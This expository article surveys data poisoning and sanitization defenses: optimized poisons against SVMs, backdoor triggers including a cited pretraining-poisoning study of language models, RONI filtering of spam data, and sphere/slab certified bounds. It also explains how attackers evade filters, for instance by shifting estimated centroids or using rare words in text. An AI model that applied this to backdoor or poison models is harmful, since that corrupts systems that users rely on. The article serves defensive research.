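# Outlier-based data sanitization against optimized poisons and natural-looking language model triggers

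## Optimized poisons, backdoor triggers and the idea of filtering training data

Data sanitization is the removal of suspicious examples from a training set before a model learns from it. It defends against data poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful examples to the set. Poisoning is possible because most machine learning systems learn from material that their builders did not write or check, such as users' emails, product reviews and text from the open web. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) points out that an attacker can often get data into such a system just by opening a user account.

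According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), the first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed. Landymore's *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (2026) describes a more recent attempt, a campaign that asks website owners to link to faulty code so that AI companies will collect it with their crawlers and train worse models. Poisoning can also damage large language models more subtly. 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic planted a hidden behavior in models by poisoning 0.1% of their pretraining text, and that later training on clean data did not remove it.

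### The game between attacker and defender

Most learning methods assume that the training data and the data a model is later used on come from the same distribution. This assumption justifies choosing a model by its error on the training set. An attacker who controls part of the training data can break the assumption, so *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) models learning under attack as a game between two players.

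In the version that Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, use, the game starts from a clean training set $D_c$ of $n$ examples. The attacker looks at it and adds a further $\epsilon n$ poisoned examples, $D_p$. The defender receives the mixture without knowing which examples are which. For each input $x$ with label $y$ the defender computes a score $s(x,y)$ that says how anomalous the example looks, and throws out everything above a threshold $\tau_y$, perhaps the worst-scoring 5% of each class. The region that the filter accepts is the feasible set:

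$$\mathcal{F} = \{(x,y) : s(x,y) < \tau_y\}$$

The defender then trains on whatever lies inside it, $(D_c \cup D_p) \cap \mathcal{F}$.

Here the poison rate $\epsilon$ is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples, so 3% means three poisoned examples for every hundred clean ones. Papers on backdoors often compute the rate within a single class instead, which makes it about ten times higher for the same attack on a ten-class dataset.

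Koh and colleagues assume the attacker knows the clean data, the training procedure and the test set. They acknowledge that a real attacker may know less, but they want a defense that does not depend on secrecy. Their results are therefore close to worst cases, and a filter that fails against this attacker could still stop one who knows less. However, the attacker can only add examples, not alter existing ones.

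The game also assumes that the defender trains the model. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) distinguish three cases: training from scratch on collected data, fine-tuning a downloaded model, and outsourcing all of the training to another company. Sanitization fits the first case. It helps only partly in the second, since the downloaded model may already be compromised. In the third, if the outside company is the attacker, the defender has nothing to filter.

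### Lowering accuracy with optimized poisons

The early attacks aimed to make a classifier worse on everything. The literature calls them indiscriminate, availability or denial-of-service attacks; "accuracy-lowering" is plainer. Their standard victim is the support vector machine, or SVM. In its linear form an SVM separates two classes with a flat boundary, which in two dimensions is a line. It computes $w^\top x + b$ for an input $x$ and predicts the class $+1$ or $-1$ from the sign. Training chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimize the average hinge loss,

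$$\ell(w,b;x,y) = \max\{0,\; 1 - y(w^\top x + b)\},$$

plus a penalty on large weights. An example on the correct side of the boundary, with some room to spare, has a loss of zero. For an example on the wrong side the loss keeps growing the further out it lies, and it has no ceiling.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, studied how much harm one added training example could do. They fixed the example's label and adjusted its content step by step, each time following the gradient, the direction in which the SVM's hinge loss on a separate validation set rises fastest. A training example whose content is calculated to do the most damage is an optimized poison. They tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, with 100 training images. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the error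 from 2–5% to 15–20%. The ordinary image with a flipped label that they started from raised it much less.

The result is striking because one image in 100 is a poison rate of only about 1%, but the training set was very small. Biggio and colleagues also note that the attack is limited in practice because the attacker must control the label, and a spammer cannot decide how recipients will mark a message. Later measurements vary widely by dataset. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the best known attacks on undefended linear SVMs at a poison rate of 3%. Error rose by less than 4 percentage points on the digit pairs 1–7 and 6–9, by about 9 on photographs of dogs and fish, and by more than 30 on the Enron collection of spam and ordinary email.

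A toy example in the plane shows why these poisons are powerful and why the results vary. The clean data are 50 examples labeled $+1$ at the point $(1.5, 0)$ and 50 labeled $-1$ at $(-1.5, 0)$. The boundary must pass through the origin, so $b = 0$, and the weight penalty is used only to break ties. The SVM learns $w = (2/3, 0)$, which gives a vertical boundary and zero loss on every example. The attacker then adds three poisoned examples at $(R, 0)$, on the positive side but labeled $-1$.

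The gradient of the hinge loss is $-yx$ for any example with positive loss, so each such example pulls on the weights with a force equal to its distance from the origin. If the first weight shrinks below 2/3, the clean examples pull it back with a total force of $100 \times 1.5 = 150$, while the poisoned examples pull the other way with a force of $3R$. The boundary does not move until $R$ passes 50, when the weight falls to just below zero and the classifier misclassifies every clean example.

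A few points can outweigh many if they lie far enough out, like weights on a lever. Three mislabeled examples placed inside the positive cluster achieve nothing. To succeed, they must lie more than thirty times as far from the origin as any clean example, which makes them easy to spot. If a filter removed everything beyond a distance of 4, the attacker would need 38 poisoned examples instead of three.

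The real search behaved in much the same way. In a two-dimensional experiment with classes centered on the same two points, Biggio and colleagues confined the poison to a box reaching 4 units in each direction, and with a linear SVM the search moved it straight to a corner. (A curved boundary can change this. With the radial kernel they also tried, an example's influence fades with distance, so moving the poison far out gains the attacker nothing.) Koh and colleagues use the same reasoning to motivate outlier filters in general. Poison that resembles clean data will hardly change the model, so the attacker has to put it somewhere unusual, where the defender can look for it.

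This is usually true, but not always. If the clean clusters are moved in to $\pm 0.1$, the three poisoned examples need to reach only 3.3, which is inside the limit of 4. Similarly, Suya and colleagues find by proof and experiment that linear models resist poison when the classes are well separated and tightly packed and poison is restricted to a small region. The optimized digits did not look strange either. As the search went on, the foot of a 7 labeled as a 1 straightened until the image began to resemble a 1.

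### Backdoors

A backdoor is a learned behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which may be a pattern, a word, a style or a subject. Here the attacker wants the model to work well the rest of the time. Two measurements therefore go together. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. For a target label $t$ it is

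$$\Pr[\hat h(\text{patch}(x)) = t \mid h^*(x) \neq t],$$

where "patch" adds the trigger, $\hat h$ is the trained model and $h^*$ gives the true label. The condition matters, because a triggered input that really belongs to class $t$ would count as a success for any decent model. Even so, the definition leaves room for choices. The 92.7% success rate that 凤凰网 reports for the largest model in the Berkeley, Illinois and Anthropic study counts a test as a success if any one of 32 sampled answers contained the attacker's command.

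Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built the standard example of a backdoor trigger. They copied some training images, added a fixed mark, gave the copies a label of their choice and trained a network on the originals and copies together. This method needs no gradient and no search for damaging content. On MNIST the mark was one bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in a corner that is otherwise always dark. Across all 90 combinations of true digit and target digit, error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the marked copies, and the backdoored network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.9% of marked images.

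They then tested American traffic signs, using triggers about the size of a sticky note. The backdoored networks classified more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2% for the three triggers they tried, compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. With one of the triggers, however, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs dropped from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a user who checked each class separately might have noticed.

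BadNets is weaker evidence about poisoned data than its fame suggests, because the attacker is the company hired to train the model. Gu and colleagues sometimes had to adjust the training settings to make the backdoor work, and the share of triggered images they describe as sufficient, 10%, is large. Two later results address most of these weaknesses. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, also from 2017, reports success rates above 90% from a small number of added samples. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018), the attacker can only supply data. On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, 250 poisoned images (5% of one class, or 0.5% of the whole set) were enough for a success rate of about 90%. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 92–93%, the same as without poison.

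The toy example shows why so few poisoned examples are enough. All 100 clean examples lie on the horizontal axis, so their second coordinate is zero and the second weight has no effect on their scores. Suppose the trigger is a shift of 3 units upward. A poisoned example is then a negative one moved to $(-1.5, 3)$ and labeled $+1$. The SVM can keep its first weight at 2/3 and set the second to 2/3 as well. The poisoned example's score becomes $-1 + 2 = 1$, just enough for zero loss, while the clean examples' scores stay the same. The boundary tilts but still crosses the horizontal axis at the same point, so the clean data can't reveal the change. The poison needs no leverage because the SVM can fit it without increasing the loss on the clean examples.

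Manoj and Blum (2021) prove this formally in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. When clean data leaves some directions empty, a learner that fits its training set can end up with "two classifiers in one", the true one for ordinary inputs and the attacker's for triggered inputs. The attacker needs enough poisoned examples, but their share of the total can become vanishingly small as the clean set grows. Manoj and Blum call the spare room memorization capacity. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates their converse result, that no backdoor can succeed when this capacity is zero for the available triggers. Large neural networks presumably have ample memorization capacity. In the traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present.

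Standard performance metrics usually reveal an attack that lowers accuracy, as NIST notes, but only after the model has been trained. A backdoor barely changes those metrics, so the defender has more reason to inspect the data itself. Manoj and Blum prove that, under certain assumptions, learning a backdoor-free model is nearly equivalent to finding and deleting the poisoned examples.

### Three questions to ask of a filter

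Whether a filter can find those examples depends on what it measures, what it compares that measurement with, and what must be true of the poison for the filter to work.

One kind of filter discards examples that are far from the center of their class, measured by straight-line distance between inputs. The center is an average computed from the training set, poison included, unless the defender has trusted data, meaning examples known to be clean. The filter works only if the poison lies further out than nearly all the clean examples. In the first toy attack, the poison has to lie far out to gain leverage. A triggered digit does not, because one bright pixel out of 784 barely changes an image's distance from anything, and the wrong label is often easier to notice than the pixel. With a fluent trigger, one that reads as ordinary language, it is not obvious which measurement would make the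 poisoned text stand out.

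## Testing what each example does to accuracy

A defender who doesn't know what poison looks like can still measure its effect on accuracy. Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), one of the first published filters against poisoning, trains one model with the suspect example and another without it, then discards the example if the first model makes clearly more mistakes. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) shows how to ruin an open-source spam filter called SpamBayes, then proposes RONI as a way to repair it.

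### Two attacks on a spam filter

SpamBayes gives every word a score between 0 (typical of legitimate email) and 1 (typical of spam). If the word appears in a share $p$ of the spam in the training set and a share $q$ of the legitimate email, its raw score is

$$\frac{p}{p+q}.$$

The program smooths these scores, combines the most informative ones in a message, and labels the message legitimate, spam or unsure. Nelson and colleagues consider a legitimate email marked "unsure" nearly as bad as one marked spam, because a user who must sort the unsure mail by hand gets little help from the filter. Their attacker can get emails into the training set, but only with the label "spam".

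In the dictionary attack, each email contains a huge list of ordinary words, so training on it raises the spam score of almost everything people write. With 101 such emails in a training set of 10,000, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% poison rate makes the attack look slightly more efficient than it is, because the emails are enormous. At 2%, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined.

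In a focused attack, the attacker targets one future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and writes attack emails using words they expect it to contain. In a test with 300 attack emails and an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of each target's words changed the classification of 60% of the 20 targets.

### The test and its first results

To judge an email $Q$, RONI draws 20 training messages $T$ and 50 validation messages $V$ at random from the pool of mail. It trains SpamBayes on $T$ alone and then on $T$ plus $Q$, and counts the mistakes each version makes on $V$. It repeats this with five independent draws and averages the difference:

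$$I(Q) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\Big[\text{err}(T_i \cup \{Q\},\, V_i) - \text{err}(T_i,\, V_i)\Big]$$

If $I(Q)$ is large, $Q$ stays out of the training set.

Limiting $T$ to twenty messages makes the effect of a single poisoned email easier to detect. Suppose $T$ has ten emails of each kind, and a word appears in three of the legitimate ones and in no spam. Its raw score is 0. One dictionary email raises it to 0.23. In an inbox of 10,000 with the same proportions, one dictionary email would raise it to only 0.0007, too small a change to detect on any validation set. However, a small $T$ also magnifies the effect of harmless emails.

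Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven variants of the dictionary attack, running each variant 15 times. Training on any attack email reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam. A threshold between these values therefore caught every attack email and flagged no ordinary spam.

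The perfect score came from a very small test. Half the messages in the experiment were spam, so a validation set held about 25 legitimate emails, and the most disruptive ordinary spam message made the filter misclassify more than a sixth of them. The gap between harmless and harmful messages was 2.4 emails. Nelson and colleagues also chose the threshold from the same results it separated and did not test it on new emails. They call the experiments preliminary and say they planned larger ones.

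In his doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) ran a larger test with 100 training and 100 validation messages per draw and a less arbitrary threshold. He measured how 50 messages from the existing inbox affected accuracy, and rejected a new email only if its effect was more than three standard deviations below their median. RONI again caught every dictionary email, and each one's effect was more than five standard deviations below the median. At a poison rate of 1%, SpamBayes classified 47% of legitimate mail correctly after the attack using Usenet vocabulary, and filtering brought this back to 95%.

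This time RONI wrongly rejected about 3% of ordinary mail. With no attack under way, filtering lowered accuracy on legitimate mail by two or three percentage points but raised accuracy on spam from 80% to 87%, apparently because some ordinary emails hurt SpamBayes's accuracy more than they help it. Nelson also worries that RONI might reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, since they may look more like some legitimate mail than like earlier spam. Overall, though, the 2008 result for dictionary attacks held up.

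### Harm that falls outside the validation set

RONI failed against the focused attack in both studies because it tests each email's effect on old mail. A focused email damages the classification of one message that hasn't arrived yet, and old mail shares few words with that message. RONI works better against dictionary emails because they damage the classification of almost any legitimate message, so testing on any 50 messages will show the damage.

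In the thesis's tests, RONI removed 7% of the attack emails when the attacker guessed 10% of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker guessed all of them. The increase is probably because a longer list of words overlaps more with other people's mail. Even when the attacker guessed every word, only 21% of the targets reached the inbox as legitimate, compared with none without RONI.

One fix is to add the target to the validation set. A variant called tRONI does roughly this by checking whether particular targets become misclassified during training. But *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) points out that the defender must then know which inputs the attacker wants misclassified.

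Backdoors are harder for this test to catch, because the harm can be confined to inputs that no ordinary user would send. The Berkeley group had already come close to building one. *Misleading Learners*, their 2009 book chapter, adds an attack that gets spam into the victim's inbox. In the version in Nelson's thesis, the attacker sends innocent-looking messages with the same headers as the spam to come, and hopes that users will file them as legitimate. When these messages made up about 1% of the training set, SpamBayes misclassified more than 80% of later spam with those headers, with little effect on other mail. The headers work as a trigger, although Nelson doesn't use the word. He reports RONI results only for the dictionary and focused attacks.

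Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, state the general objection. Filters like RONI judge an example by its effect on the model's accuracy, and a defender facing a backdoor has no data containing the trigger on which that effect would appear. So these filters may work against accuracy-lowering attacks but do not apply to backdoors. The objection carries some weight coming from them, since three of the paper's authors had published a descendant of RONI the year before. (Their alternative looks for clusters in the network's internal activations.)

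The toy SVM from the previous section shows that the failure can be complete. Its training set has 20 clean examples, ten at $(1.5, 0)$ labeled $+1$ and ten at $(-1.5, 0)$ labeled $-1$, and its validation set has 50 clean examples at the same two points. The SVM learns $w = (2/3, 0)$ and makes no mistakes.

The first test uses an accuracy-lowering poison, a single example at $(51, 0)$ labeled $-1$. It pushes the first weight down with a force of 51, while the clean examples can push it up with a force of at most $20 \times 1.5 = 30$. The weight drops just below zero, and the SVM gets all 50 validation examples wrong, so RONI rejects the poison.

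Now test a backdoor poison, the negative example shifted up to $(-1.5, 3)$ and labeled $+1$. As before, the SVM fits it by learning $w = (2/3, 2/3)$, and all 50 validation examples stay correctly classified. RONI measures no harm at all. Ten more validation examples with the trigger would change the measurement, but the direction depends on their labels:

| Validation set | Errors without the poison | Errors with the poison | Measured harm |
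|---|---|---|---|
| 50 clean examples | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus 10 triggered examples with the true label $-1$ | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| The same, plus 10 triggered examples with the attacker's label $+1$ | 10 | 0 | −10 |

If a defender draws the validation set from the poisoned data, it will contain triggered examples with the attacker's labels, and RONI will score the poison as improving accuracy. Triggered validation examples with correct labels would expose the poison. But a defender who could make those on purpose would already know the trigger, and could usually search the training set for it.

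A validation set might contain a natural trigger by accident, because clean text may well mention the person or subject that serves as the trigger, whereas clean photographs don't contain a particular pattern of corner pixels. In principle, RONI is therefore more likely to detect natural triggers than artificial ones, but the advantage is small in practice. If one clean text in a thousand mentions the subject, a validation set of 50 has about a 5% chance of including even one, and a single changed answer would be indistinguishable from the fluctuations that harmless examples cause.

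### Where the clean data comes from

*A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Miller, Hu and colleagues, 2018) points out that RONI also assumes a labeled validation set and a model already trained on clean data, so that only newly arriving data can be poisoned. If the poison was in the original training set, the defender would have to consider every possible way of dividing the data into clean and poisoned parts. Koh and colleagues add that trusted data may be expensive or impossible to collect, and that a defender who has plenty of it can train on that alone.

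*Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) tested RONI, which evaluates training examples one at a time, against optimized poisons aimed at regression models (models that predict a number, such as a house price or a drug dose). RONI did not protect the models consistently, and in some cases the filtered model did worse than one with no defense. According to the paper, RONI suits spam because one email can contain a whole dictionary, whereas in most settings each example has only a small effect. Single examples also have little effect in many backdoor attacks. If an attacker needs 250 images to implant a backdoor, a test that adds a single image may find nothing, even when the validation set contains the trigger.

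One-at-a-time testing is also expensive. It takes at least one round of training per example, which Chen and colleagues consider infeasible for deep networks.

### Testing whole sources, and dropping the validation set

*Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, a 2017 paper by Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, addresses these last two problems by testing all the data from one source together, such as a sensor or a user account. The defender trains the model with and without that source's data and compares accuracy on trusted data. This takes one comparison per source, and the combined effect of many poisoned examples is easier to measure than the effect of one. The method requires records of origin that an attacker can't forge.

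They compared filtering by source with Nelson's calibrated RONI on synthetic data from simulated devices. With ten examples per device and a fifth of the devices compromised, models reached 75% accuracy after filtering by source, 51% after RONI and 50% with no filter. The setup favored filtering by source, because compromised devices sent only poison and honest devices sent none. Even so, filtering by source could lower accuracy, because rejecting an honest device throws away a lot of good data. With 50 examples per device and a tenth of the devices compromised, models reached 83% accuracy after filtering by source and 86% with no filter.

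A second version needs no trusted data. The defender splits all the data into a training half and an evaluation half. When judging a source, the defender leaves its examples out of the evaluation half. In a small simulation by Baracaldo and colleagues, removing the poison from only the training half lowered measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the evaluation half still contained mislabeled examples from the same source. Removing it from both halves raised accuracy to 93%, which exposed the poison.

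For a backdoor, however, the same precaution makes the test fail. If one source supplied all the triggered examples, leaving it out of the evaluation removes every example that carries the trigger, and the measured harm goes back to zero. Baracaldo and colleagues don't claim the test works on backdoors, since they assume an attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy. They leave sources that work together to future work.

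One later method based on this approach needs no validation set when it filters. Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González describe it in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings* (2019), for a model that keeps learning from a stream of examples. Before each update, the filter checks the probability that the current model gives to the new example's label, and skips the example if this is below a threshold. They tested it on handwritten digits, with a threshold of 0.1, against an attack meant to confuse 6s with 9s. The attack raised errors between the two digits from 12% to 25% without the filter and had no effect with it.

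This filter could be more useful against backdoors than RONI because it measures how surprising a label is rather than how much harm an example does. In the toy example, the clean SVM gives $(-1.5, 3)$ a score of $-1$, so the label $+1$ looks wrong. Collinge and colleagues didn't test the filter against backdoors. It needs a clean current model, because the attacker's label won't be surprising under a model that has already learned the backdoor. It will also miss poisoned examples with plausible labels.

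Data attribution starts from a model's prediction and estimates which training examples produced it, whereas RONI measures how each example affects accuracy. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) proposes an attribution method and criticizes RONI for needing too many training runs and for not specifying how to draw the subsets it trains on. When applied to the model's answer to a triggered input, the method doesn't need a validation set that contains triggers, but someone must have already observed the backdoor working.

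## Removing distant points and bounding the remaining damage

Measuring how far an example lies from other data takes much less computation than retraining a model to see the example's effect, and it needs no validation set. But the defender must choose what to measure the distance from, and an attacker may have tampered with that too.

*Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) describes an early sanitizer for the training data of anomaly sensors, which learn what normal network traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. A sensor trained on traffic that contains an attack will treat the attack as normal. Cretu and colleagues cut 300 hours of traffic into three-hour slices and trained a small model on each. These models voted on every packet from the next 100 hours, and the final sensor was trained only on the packets that passed. With a sensor called Anagram,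 detection of attack packets rose from 0 to 100% on all three monitored hosts, while the false alarm rate stayed below 0.4%.

The vote works because most attacks last only a few hours, so most of the small models are trained without them. When Cretu and colleagues put the same attack into every slice, detection fell to between 29% and 38%. They suggested that sites share their models of abnormal traffic, since poisoning all the sites at once would be difficult.

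Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) tested outlier removal against optimized poisons in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*. They scored each new example by its distance from trusted data of the same class, such as the distance to the fifth-nearest trusted example, and discarded it if its score was higher than that of 99% of the trusted examples. The attack used gradients to find damaging content, much as Biggio and colleagues had done, and was not designed to evade any filter. At a poison rate of 20%, it raised a linear classifier's error on the digits 1 and 7 from 4% to 39% without a filter, but only to about 7% with the better filters. On spam and ordinary email, the attack raised the error from 11% to 20% without a filter. Filtering by the fifth-nearest example kept the error at 11% at every poison rate, so the filter was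 probably catching all the poison.

The defender in these tests had as much trusted data as training data, which is a generous assumption. The filter also worked less well against a cruder attack that flips the labels of randomly chosen emails without changing their content. At the same poison rate, this attack raised the error to just 18%, but filtering only lowered it to 15%. Flipped examples lie closer to the clean data, so they do less damage and are harder to find.

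Outlier removal therefore prevents most of the damage by an attacker who ignores it. An attacker who knows about the filter could search for the most harmful poison among the examples it accepts. Testing known attacks can't show how much damage this could do, because someone may invent a stronger attack. Steinhardt and colleagues wanted a certificate, which is a bound on the damage from any attack that passes the filter.

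### Spheres and slabs

They analyzed two simple filters. Both start from the centroid $\mu_y$ of each class, the average of all inputs with label $y$. The sphere filter accepts examples within a distance $r_y$ of their class centroid:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{sphere}} = \{(x,y) : \|x-\mu_y\|_2 \le r_y\}$$

The slab filter looks only at position along the line that joins the two centroids:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{slab}} = \{(x,y) : |\langle x-\mu_y,\; \mu_y-\mu_{-y}\rangle| \le s_y\}$$

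The angle brackets denote an inner product. Its absolute value is the distance between $x$ and its own centroid along the line joining the two centroids, multiplied by the distance between them.

In the toy example from the first section, the centroids are $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$, which are 3 units apart. Suppose the thresholds are $r = 4$ and $s = 6$ for both classes, so the slab allows 2 units of movement in either direction along the line between the centroids. An example at $(1.5, 0)$ labeled $-1$ is at the center of the wrong class. It is 3 units from the negative centroid, so it passes the sphere filter, but its slab score is $3 \times 3 = 9$, so it fails the slab filter. An example at $(-1.5, 5)$ labeled $-1$ is 5 units from its centroid, so it fails the sphere filter, but it passes the slab filter with a score of zero.

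The sphere alone is weak when inputs have many features, because small deviations add up. If 784 pixels varied independently with a standard deviation of 1, a typical clean image would be about 28 units from its centroid, so the radius would have to be at least that large to keep it. An attacker could then place a poisoned point 28 units away in a single direction, where clean images rarely stray by more than 3. The slab prevents this in the direction between the centroids, which is a rough guess at the direction the classifier relies on. Koh and colleagues describe the slab as treating only one dimension as relevant, whereas the sphere treats them all equally.

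Steinhardt and colleagues used the two filters together. When they plotted the accepted regions, they set the thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data, a strict setting at which each filter alone would discard 30% of the clean examples.

### From test loss to a bound

Let $L(\theta; D)$ be the total loss of a model $\theta$ on a dataset $D$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the model the defender trains after filtering. The attacker wants $\hat\theta$ to have a high average loss on new inputs, written $\mathbf{L}(\hat\theta)$. Computing the worst case directly is hard because each choice of poison leads to a different trained model, so Steinhardt and colleagues replace this computation with an easier one in four steps.

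First, they approximate the test loss by the average loss on the $n$ clean training examples:

$$\mathbf{L}(\hat\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{n} L(\hat\theta; D_c)$$

This is reasonable if the training set is large and a limit on the size of the weights prevents overfitting.

Next, they add the loss on whatever poison got through the filter. Losses are never negative, so the total can only rise:

$$\tfrac{1}{n} L(\hat\theta; D_c) \le \tfrac{1}{n} L(\hat\theta; D_c \cup (D_p \cap \mathcal{F}))$$

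This makes the problem much simpler, though it may look wasteful. The defender's training already minimizes the loss on the mixed data, and the attacker is now trying to maximize that same loss.

The third step assumes that the clean examples lost to the filter make little difference to the model. The worst case is then approximately bounded by a minimax value, the result when the attacker picks the most damaging poison and the defender responds with the best-fitting model:

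$$M = \max_{D_p \subseteq \mathcal{F}} \; \min_{\theta} \; \tfrac{1}{n} L(\theta; D_c \cup D_p)$$

Finally, they reverse the order of play. If the defender had to commit to a model first, the attacker could only do better, so the reversed game gives an upper bound on $M$. It is also easier to solve. Against a fixed model, the attacker's best choice is to repeat the one accepted example with the highest loss. Every model $\theta$ therefore gives a bound:

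$$M \le U(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{n} L(\theta; D_c) + \epsilon \max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}} \ell(\theta; x,y)$$

To find a model that makes $U$ small, Steinhardt and colleagues use online learning, in which a model updates in rounds as examples arrive. In each round, the procedure finds the accepted example on which the current model has the highest loss, records it, and adjusts the model to lower its loss on the clean data and on that example. It runs for $\epsilon n$ rounds, one for each poisoned example that the attacker may add.

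The smallest $U$ from any round, $U^*$, is the upper bound. The recorded examples form a candidate attack. There are exactly $\epsilon n$ of them and they all lie inside the feasible set, so an attacker could use them, and the loss after training on them can't exceed $M$. $M$ therefore lies between this loss and $U^*$, and the same run produces both.

The two bounds approach each other because the learner's average regret shrinks toward zero as the rounds go on. This is a standard property of online learning with a convex loss, which has no local minima apart from the global one. Regret is the learner's total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the best single model chosen in hindsight. The learner's loss in each round is $U$ for its current model, so its average loss is at least $U^*$. The best single model in hindsight is the one that training on the clean data and the recorded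 examples would produce. The gap between the bounds is therefore at most the regret divided by the number of rounds.

The toy example can be solved by hand. With weights $(2/3, 0)$ the clean loss is zero. The accepted example with the highest loss is at $(0.5, 0)$ with the label $-1$, as far right as the slab allows, and its loss is $1 + 0.5 \times 2/3 = 4/3$. At a poison rate of 3%, this gives $U = 0.03 \times 4/3 = 0.04$. The hinge loss is at least 1 on every misclassified input, so an average loss of 0.04 means an error of at most 4%. With no filter, the best bound is 1.03, which rules out no error rate. This is consistent with the attack, in which three distant examples were enough to make this classifier get everything wrong.

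Training on three copies of that worst example gives a loss of 0.04 on the mixed data, so the upper bound and the attack match exactly. But the clean loss is still zero, because the poison pulls on the weights with a force of only 1.5, against 150 from the clean data, and the model fits the three poisoned examples badly. The second step counted their loss as if it were damage. Paudice and colleagues complain that the certificate bounds the loss rather than classification errors, and that it may be quite loose. The first complaint matters little for the hinge loss, since a bound on the loss is also a bound on the error. The second is fair in this example, because the bound on clean loss is tight only when the model fits the poison.

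### Images hold up and text does not

Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the defender the true centroids, computed without any poison. No real defender has these, but if an attack succeeds even with them, better estimates of the centroids won't stop it. They trained linear SVMs on four datasets. MNIST-1-7 has 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7. Dogfish has 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, and an existing neural network reduced each photograph to 2,048 features. The other two were the Enron emails and a set of IMDB movie reviews.

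At a poison rate of 30%, no attack tested raised the error above 4% on either image dataset, while the certified bounds were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. Except at low poison rates, the models fitted the poison almost perfectly, so the clean loss came close to its bound. The candidate attack also did more harm than flipping labels or following gradients from an ordinary starting point, which suggests that tests with the older attacks had overstated how well these filters work.

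The filters are only partly responsible for these results, since Suya and colleagues found MNIST-1-7 hard to poison even without a filter. But they tested a poison rate of only 3%, and the bound stays impressively low at 30%.

On the IMDB dataset, adding 750 poisoned reviews to 25,000 (a 3% poison rate) raised error from 12% to 23%. The attack had to pass the same two filters, again computed from the true centroids. A stronger attack may exist, because the best attack fell well short of the upper bound on both text datasets. However, the bound allows fractions of words, while a poisoned review must contain whole words.

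Text gives the attacker more freedom because it has many features, most of them irrelevant to the label. The IMDB data records which of 89,527 words appear in each review. A review with 200 different words is roughly $\sqrt{200} \approx 14$ units from its centroid, whichever words they are, so the sphere has to accept almost any selection of 200 words. The slab doesn't help much either. If a word appears in at most one in a thousand reviews in either class, the centroids can differ by at most 0.001 in that coordinate, so the word barely changes the slab score, but the classifier may still give it a large weight. Thousands of rare words therefore enlarge the feasible set without moving the two classes further apart.

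Suya and colleagues' measurements on Enron support this explanation. They divided the gap between the classes by the range of positions open to poison, both measured along the direction the classifier uses. The sphere and slab filters shrank that range enough to raise the ratio from 0.01 to 0.11. But an attack still raised the error from 3% to 29%, compared with 35% without the filters. The filters could not change how much the classes overlap. The gap between the classes is only 1.2 standard deviations in Enron, compared with more than 6 in MNIST-1-7, so a small shift of the boundary misclassifies many emails.

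### Centroids that the attacker can move

A defender without trusted data has to estimate the centroids from the poisoned training set. Steinhardt and colleagues repeated the image experiments with estimated centroids, and at high poison rates the protection collapsed:

| Dataset | Poison rate | Centroids | Error without poison | Highest error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3% | True | 12% | 23% |
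| MNIST-1-7 | 30% | True | 1% | 4% or less |
| MNIST-1-7 | 30% | Estimated | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | 30% | True | 1% | 4% or less |
| Dogfish | 30% | Estimated | 1% | 22% |

In the successful attack on MNIST-1-7, nearly all the poison was at one location. It pulled the estimated centroid toward that location, which rotated the slab so that it included points far outside the original feasible set. The sphere was too large to exclude those points on its own.

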